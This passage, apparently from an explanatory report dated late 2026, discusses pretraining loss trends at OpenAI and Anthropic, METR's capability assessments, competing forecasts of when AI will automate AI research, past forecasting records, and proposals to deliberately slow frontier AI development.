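OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data. All 13 models predicted the same code, so unusually hard passages would have raised every model's loss. The differences between models should therefore be more reliable than the losses themselves. But the code may not represent text in general. Raschka says that companies can still adjust the amount of code in their training data. If OpenAI increased it in 2026, the loss on code could have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary prose.

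### Anthropic's curve and the missing bend in capability

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

Anthropic's pretraining had not stalled, and its bend is milder, which supports the backlog explanation for much of OpenAI's bend. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. Something that affected both companies, such as help from AI or faster growth in compute, may explain the part of the bend they share.

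The two companies' losses are not directly comparable, because they used different test data and different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token without making its models better at predicting text.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, which Kinniment and colleagues had introduced in November, changed pace in early 2026. If pretraining suddenly began improving several times faster, capability might have been expected to speed up at the same time. Kinniment and two other METR researchers suggested in a note on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the pretraining loss hardly changes.

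For example, suppose the capability index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 14 of those points might have come from better use of long outputs and only one from pretraining. In 2026, eight might have come from better use of long outputs and seven from pretraining. Pretraining's contribution would have grown sevenfold, but the index would still rise in a straight line.

This explanation fits Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but barely changed the loss. METR offers it only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, gains from long outputs slowed at OpenAI just as pretraining improved, and we can't use the sevenfold change in loss to estimate how much faster capability advanced.

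The straight line in the ECI also does not contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic. It found a change in one company's scores starting in October 2025, while the METR note covers the months when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

### Data that would settle the question

Raschka asked for a plot of loss against training compute, which would separate two of the explanations. The new models would lie on the old curve if OpenAI simply used more compute, and below it if the company found better methods or data. Other figures would test the remaining explanations.

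| Explanation | Useful data | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Loss and training compute for each model | New models lie on the old curve |
| Backlog of human research | When people made each improvement and when OpenAI first used it | Most improvements date from before 2026, and the decline slows once the company has used them |
| AI-made improvements | A record of what people and AI each contributed | AI's share grows, and loss at a given compute keeps falling quickly |
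| Change of tokenizer | Loss per character instead of per token | The bend shrinks or disappears |
| Small or unusual test set | Losses on much more code and prose, with margins of error | The bend is weaker on other text |

Loss per character should be easy to publish. It is the total loss on a text divided by its number of characters, so it does not depend on how a model splits the text. Several people at OpenAI replied to Davidmanheim's objection that such an adjustment would not be hard.

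AI's contribution is the hardest to measure because people and models work on the same projects. A company could randomly assign similar research projects to teams that use its newest model and teams that use a year-old one, then compare how much each team's results improve a test model. Small projects would miss improvements that work only in very large training runs, but the comparison would still be better evidence than asking researchers how much faster they feel they work.

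Monthly figures for staff numbers and experiment compute would help separate AI's effect from the effects of hiring and new chips. METR examined data on Anthropic's staff and training compute, as well as estimates of its algorithmic progress, but redactions prevent outside researchers from repeating the analysis.

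## Forecasts of AI progress and whether the pace will continue

In November 2026, one group of forecasters expected AI to take over AI research from people during 2027. Six months earlier, the typical expert on a large panel did not expect AI to outdo good professionals in every desk job until around 2050. The gap is partly due to the different milestones, but the forecasters also used different methods. Forecasters can extend a past trend, model the resources that go into AI, compare AI with earlier technologies, or ask experts and people with good forecasting records.

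### Extending a trend

Extending a trend assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep driving it at the same rate. If a time horizon is $H_0$ hours now and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{t/d}$$

The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated, it would be $27\times 2^{12/3.6}$, or about 270 hours, a year later. If it doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in March 2025, it would be $27\times 2^{12/7}$, or about 90 hours. The table also includes METR's estimate from January 2026 and extends each trend to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

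| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours | Mid-2030 |
| Models from 2023 to January 2026 | 4.3 months | 187 hours | 1,290 hours | Early 2029 |
| METR's November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 272 hours | 2,740 hours | Autumn 2028 |

The choice of fitting period thus changes the two-year forecast more than ninefold. A long period averages over any change of pace, but a short one contains so few models that a single unusually strong one can skew the trend. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and Todd often set forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, which turned out to be too low.

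The same choice affects forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming, a milestone it calls the automated coder. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date, by which he gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. One reason was that he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5.

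Another reason was that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, doublings, which is six months at his new pace. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call relying on such a judgement a huge weakness of the method, since it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

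They therefore tried a different trend, the factor $u$ by which AI speeds up programmers. If $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the time until it reaches the level of an automated coder is

$$d\times\log_2\frac{u_{\text{end}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up factor of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 at the end. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. But the current factor is hard to measure. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date by almost two years.

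### Modelling inputs

An input-based model estimates future AI capability from computing power, research staff and money. It can predict a change of pace that extending the past trend in a straight line would miss, such as a slowdown when chips or electric power run short. It assumes that the relationship between inputs and capability will stay roughly the same, or that the forecaster knows how it will change.

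Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolated the growth of computing power, electricity and data, and estimated the effects on software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Epoch AI (2026) also describes GATE, an economic model in which AI automates some work and the added output pays for more chips and research, which let AI automate more work. In GATE, investment in AI can exceed a fifth of the economy's yearly output. This figure comes from the model's equations, which Epoch AI still wanted to calibrate with real data.

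The AI Futures Project's model adds the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Nobody knows how strong each link in the loop is, so the group runs the model many times with different values and uses the spread of results as its forecast. The true value may fall outside even a wide spread. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the figure the group later inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

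### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

Electric power stations opened in the 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still drove only about 5% of the machinery in American factories. Most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors instead of one central engine. If AI follows this pattern, its main effects will come decades after the technology works. The delay could be shorter if AI is more like a smartphone app, which can reach hundreds of millions of people in a few years because nobody has to rebuild anything to use it.

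The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of how AI's importance will compare with that of past developments. The institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events. Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be a technology of the century, like electricity, and another 35% chance that it would rank even higher, with agriculture or the rise of humans. These forecasts cover how large AI's effects might be but not how quickly its abilities will improve.

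### Asking experts and trained forecasters

Surveys rely on the judgment of people who know a field or have predicted other events well. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher Katja Grace led a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense, and either date alone would give a false impression of precision.

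Forecasts also change quickly. AI Impacts reports that both dates were one to five decades earlier than in the previous survey, conducted 14 months before.

A median also does not show how much experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who introduced the institute's panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

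### Early predictions and later surveys

The first well-known forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Early programs had proved simple theorems and solved puzzles, and their creators assumed that more of the same methods would solve harder problems.

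The 2016 survey did much better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 352 researchers' predictions about 32 milestones with what had happened six years later, and judged them about right overall.

Forecasters then began to underestimate language models. In 2021, forecasters in a contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, to be about 13% a year later, but it was 50%. In December 2024 Grace surveyed more than 1,000 researchers on when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd gives their median answer as 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 28 years before the median forecast.

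The institute's experts were closer in 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Counting help made the question easier to satisfy, but even these experts did not expect a solution within about a year.

### Todd's score for 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with events and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, but AI experts did too. Todd himself had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score had already reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but models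 had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low, though by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, however, was $225 billion, which may have been too high. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

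The choice of questions favours his conclusion. He mostly examined questions he had forecast himself, and the largest misses concern mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. Its unexpected success could therefore explain several of the misses, which makes them weaker evidence about forecasting in general than the same number of unrelated errors.

A separate survey about 2025 had more mixed results. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end-of-year FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. They underestimated scores on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, expecting 88% when the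 best score was 81%.

"Almost everyone" is too strong for 2025, at least for forecasts less than a year ahead, but it fits 2026 better. Todd's explanation is that he and others gave too little weight to the faster trend since 2024 and to further acceleration. He also underrated small percentage gains on benchmarks where scores were still near zero. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes.

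### Predictions by company leaders

Todd thought company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. The site counts all three predictions as failures.

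Even good technology may not have the effect people predict. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years. But the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and there was still a shortage.

Of the five forecasts the site had settled by August, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. But the site selects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and uses AI models to check its verdicts. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, though by Todd's rule of thumb it would be nearly right. Being a year off matters less in a forecast about 2040 than in one a company uses to plan next year's budget.

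AI company leaders also have an incentive to be optimistic because they raise money from investors. Their revenue forecasts are easier to check than their claims about intelligence. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report from October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections, even though the industry as a whole had beaten the superforecasters' estimate.

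### How *AI 2027* has compared with events

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* made many numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario placed 13 months after publication would take about 20 months.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because the group now thought it had overestimated the speedup at the start.

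The 65% depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging all the predictions directly, instead of averaging within categories first, gives 75%. New data had raised the group's preliminary figure to about 75% by July, and in August the group put the range at 70–90%. The group graded its own work, but it published the individual results in a spreadsheet.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI advances from automating all programming to far exceeding human intelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. These dates assume that the later, faster part of the scenario will be delayed by the same proportion as the earlier part. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a longer delay because they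 thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

### Reasons to expect faster progress

By November the group had reversed that adjustment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

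| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each added ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

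The first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. Their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, the low end of what METR would have found unsurprising, several of these dates would all shift later.

The forecasters' views changed quickly. In August, Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Three months later, he thought the harder milestone was likely in 2027. The group's model had given the reported event a probability below 4%, so either the model or the report might have been wrong, and the group mostly concluded that the model was.

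The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast that month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that AI surpassing human experts in every field was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, and expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. AI has solved famous math problems by trying many approaches and connecting ideas from distant fields, but there is little evidence that it can ask profound new questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research because mathematicians want new theories, while AI companies mainly want methods that improve models, whether or not anyone understands why they work. He cites a researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because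 the necessary ideas already existed.

The analogy is weakest in how results are checked. A computer can check a proof with little time or computing power, but finding out whether a training method works in the largest models may take weeks on thousands of chips. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is also hard to apply to tasks where success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. But researchers can try many improvements in small models first, so AI could speed up research a great deal even if some tests remain slow.

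In a later episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive in ordinary jobs, as he had argued for a year and a half. But his forecast requires only that AI research be an exception at first.

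### Reasons to expect slower progress

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep speeding up research with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that this will happen on a large scale within three years, because he finds the current evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

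Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median forecast is later because he expects progress to keep depending on growth in computing power and data, and that growth requires factories, power stations and time. Davidson shares some of this caution, although he now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he used to.

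The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even later dates. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do, the median date for that agreement was 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters. Without that assumption, those dates correspond to roughly a 40% chance of agreement by then. The agreement could also come some time after the technology.

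The panel's short-term forecasts help explain these dates. When the survey opened in April 2026, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is a doubling about every seven months, the same pace as before 2024. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight in 2030 would mean doubling less than once every two years.

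The experts may have had good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but it had not begun by November. They also answered before the summer's advances in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their forecasts for 2047 and 2050 are a somewhat outdated record of expert opinion. It is too early to judge the forecasts' accuracy.

### How long the effects may take

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects on the economy will probably unfold over decades, however fast its abilities improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because companies must reorganise, workers must learn new habits, and laws and safety rules must change. In medicine and other high-stakes work, users also need evidence that a system is reliable,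 which takes time to collect.

GDP and employment had shown no large changes by late 2026, which fits this argument. So does a study reported by Ars Technica and quoted by AI Forecast Ledger, which found that AI agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. Revenue is evidence against it. *AI 2027* expected the largest AI company to have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion, so businesses were adopting AI faster than even an aggressive scenario assumed.

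Slow adoption outside AI companies would not necessarily slow AI research, because these companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. But it could slow research indirectly. Companies are spending on chips because they expect much higher revenue, and if customers take decades to reorganise, investors may stop paying for larger data centres. Either rapid economic change or rapid gains in AI ability could therefore happen without the other, although each makes the other more likely.

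### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments can also choose to slow AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the details. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and its main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

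Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run will probably have little effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because research continues during that time, and the training run can then use any better methods found in the meantime. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished other pretraining runs and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

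A proposed waiting period would do more, because it would interrupt the feedback loop itself. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, and the rule would apply again to every new model.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
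| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they come from the same model under which Anthropic's recent speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

One company's delay does little if its competitors continue. Amodei wrote that the leading US companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement, and thinks making the risks very small would take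 many years of slower development.

A ten-year slowdown would affect the forecast dates more than most of the disagreements about doubling times do. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would actually happen, including any pauses or new laws. If governments agreed to a ten-year pause, the later dates could prove right even if the AI Futures Project had judged the technology correctly.
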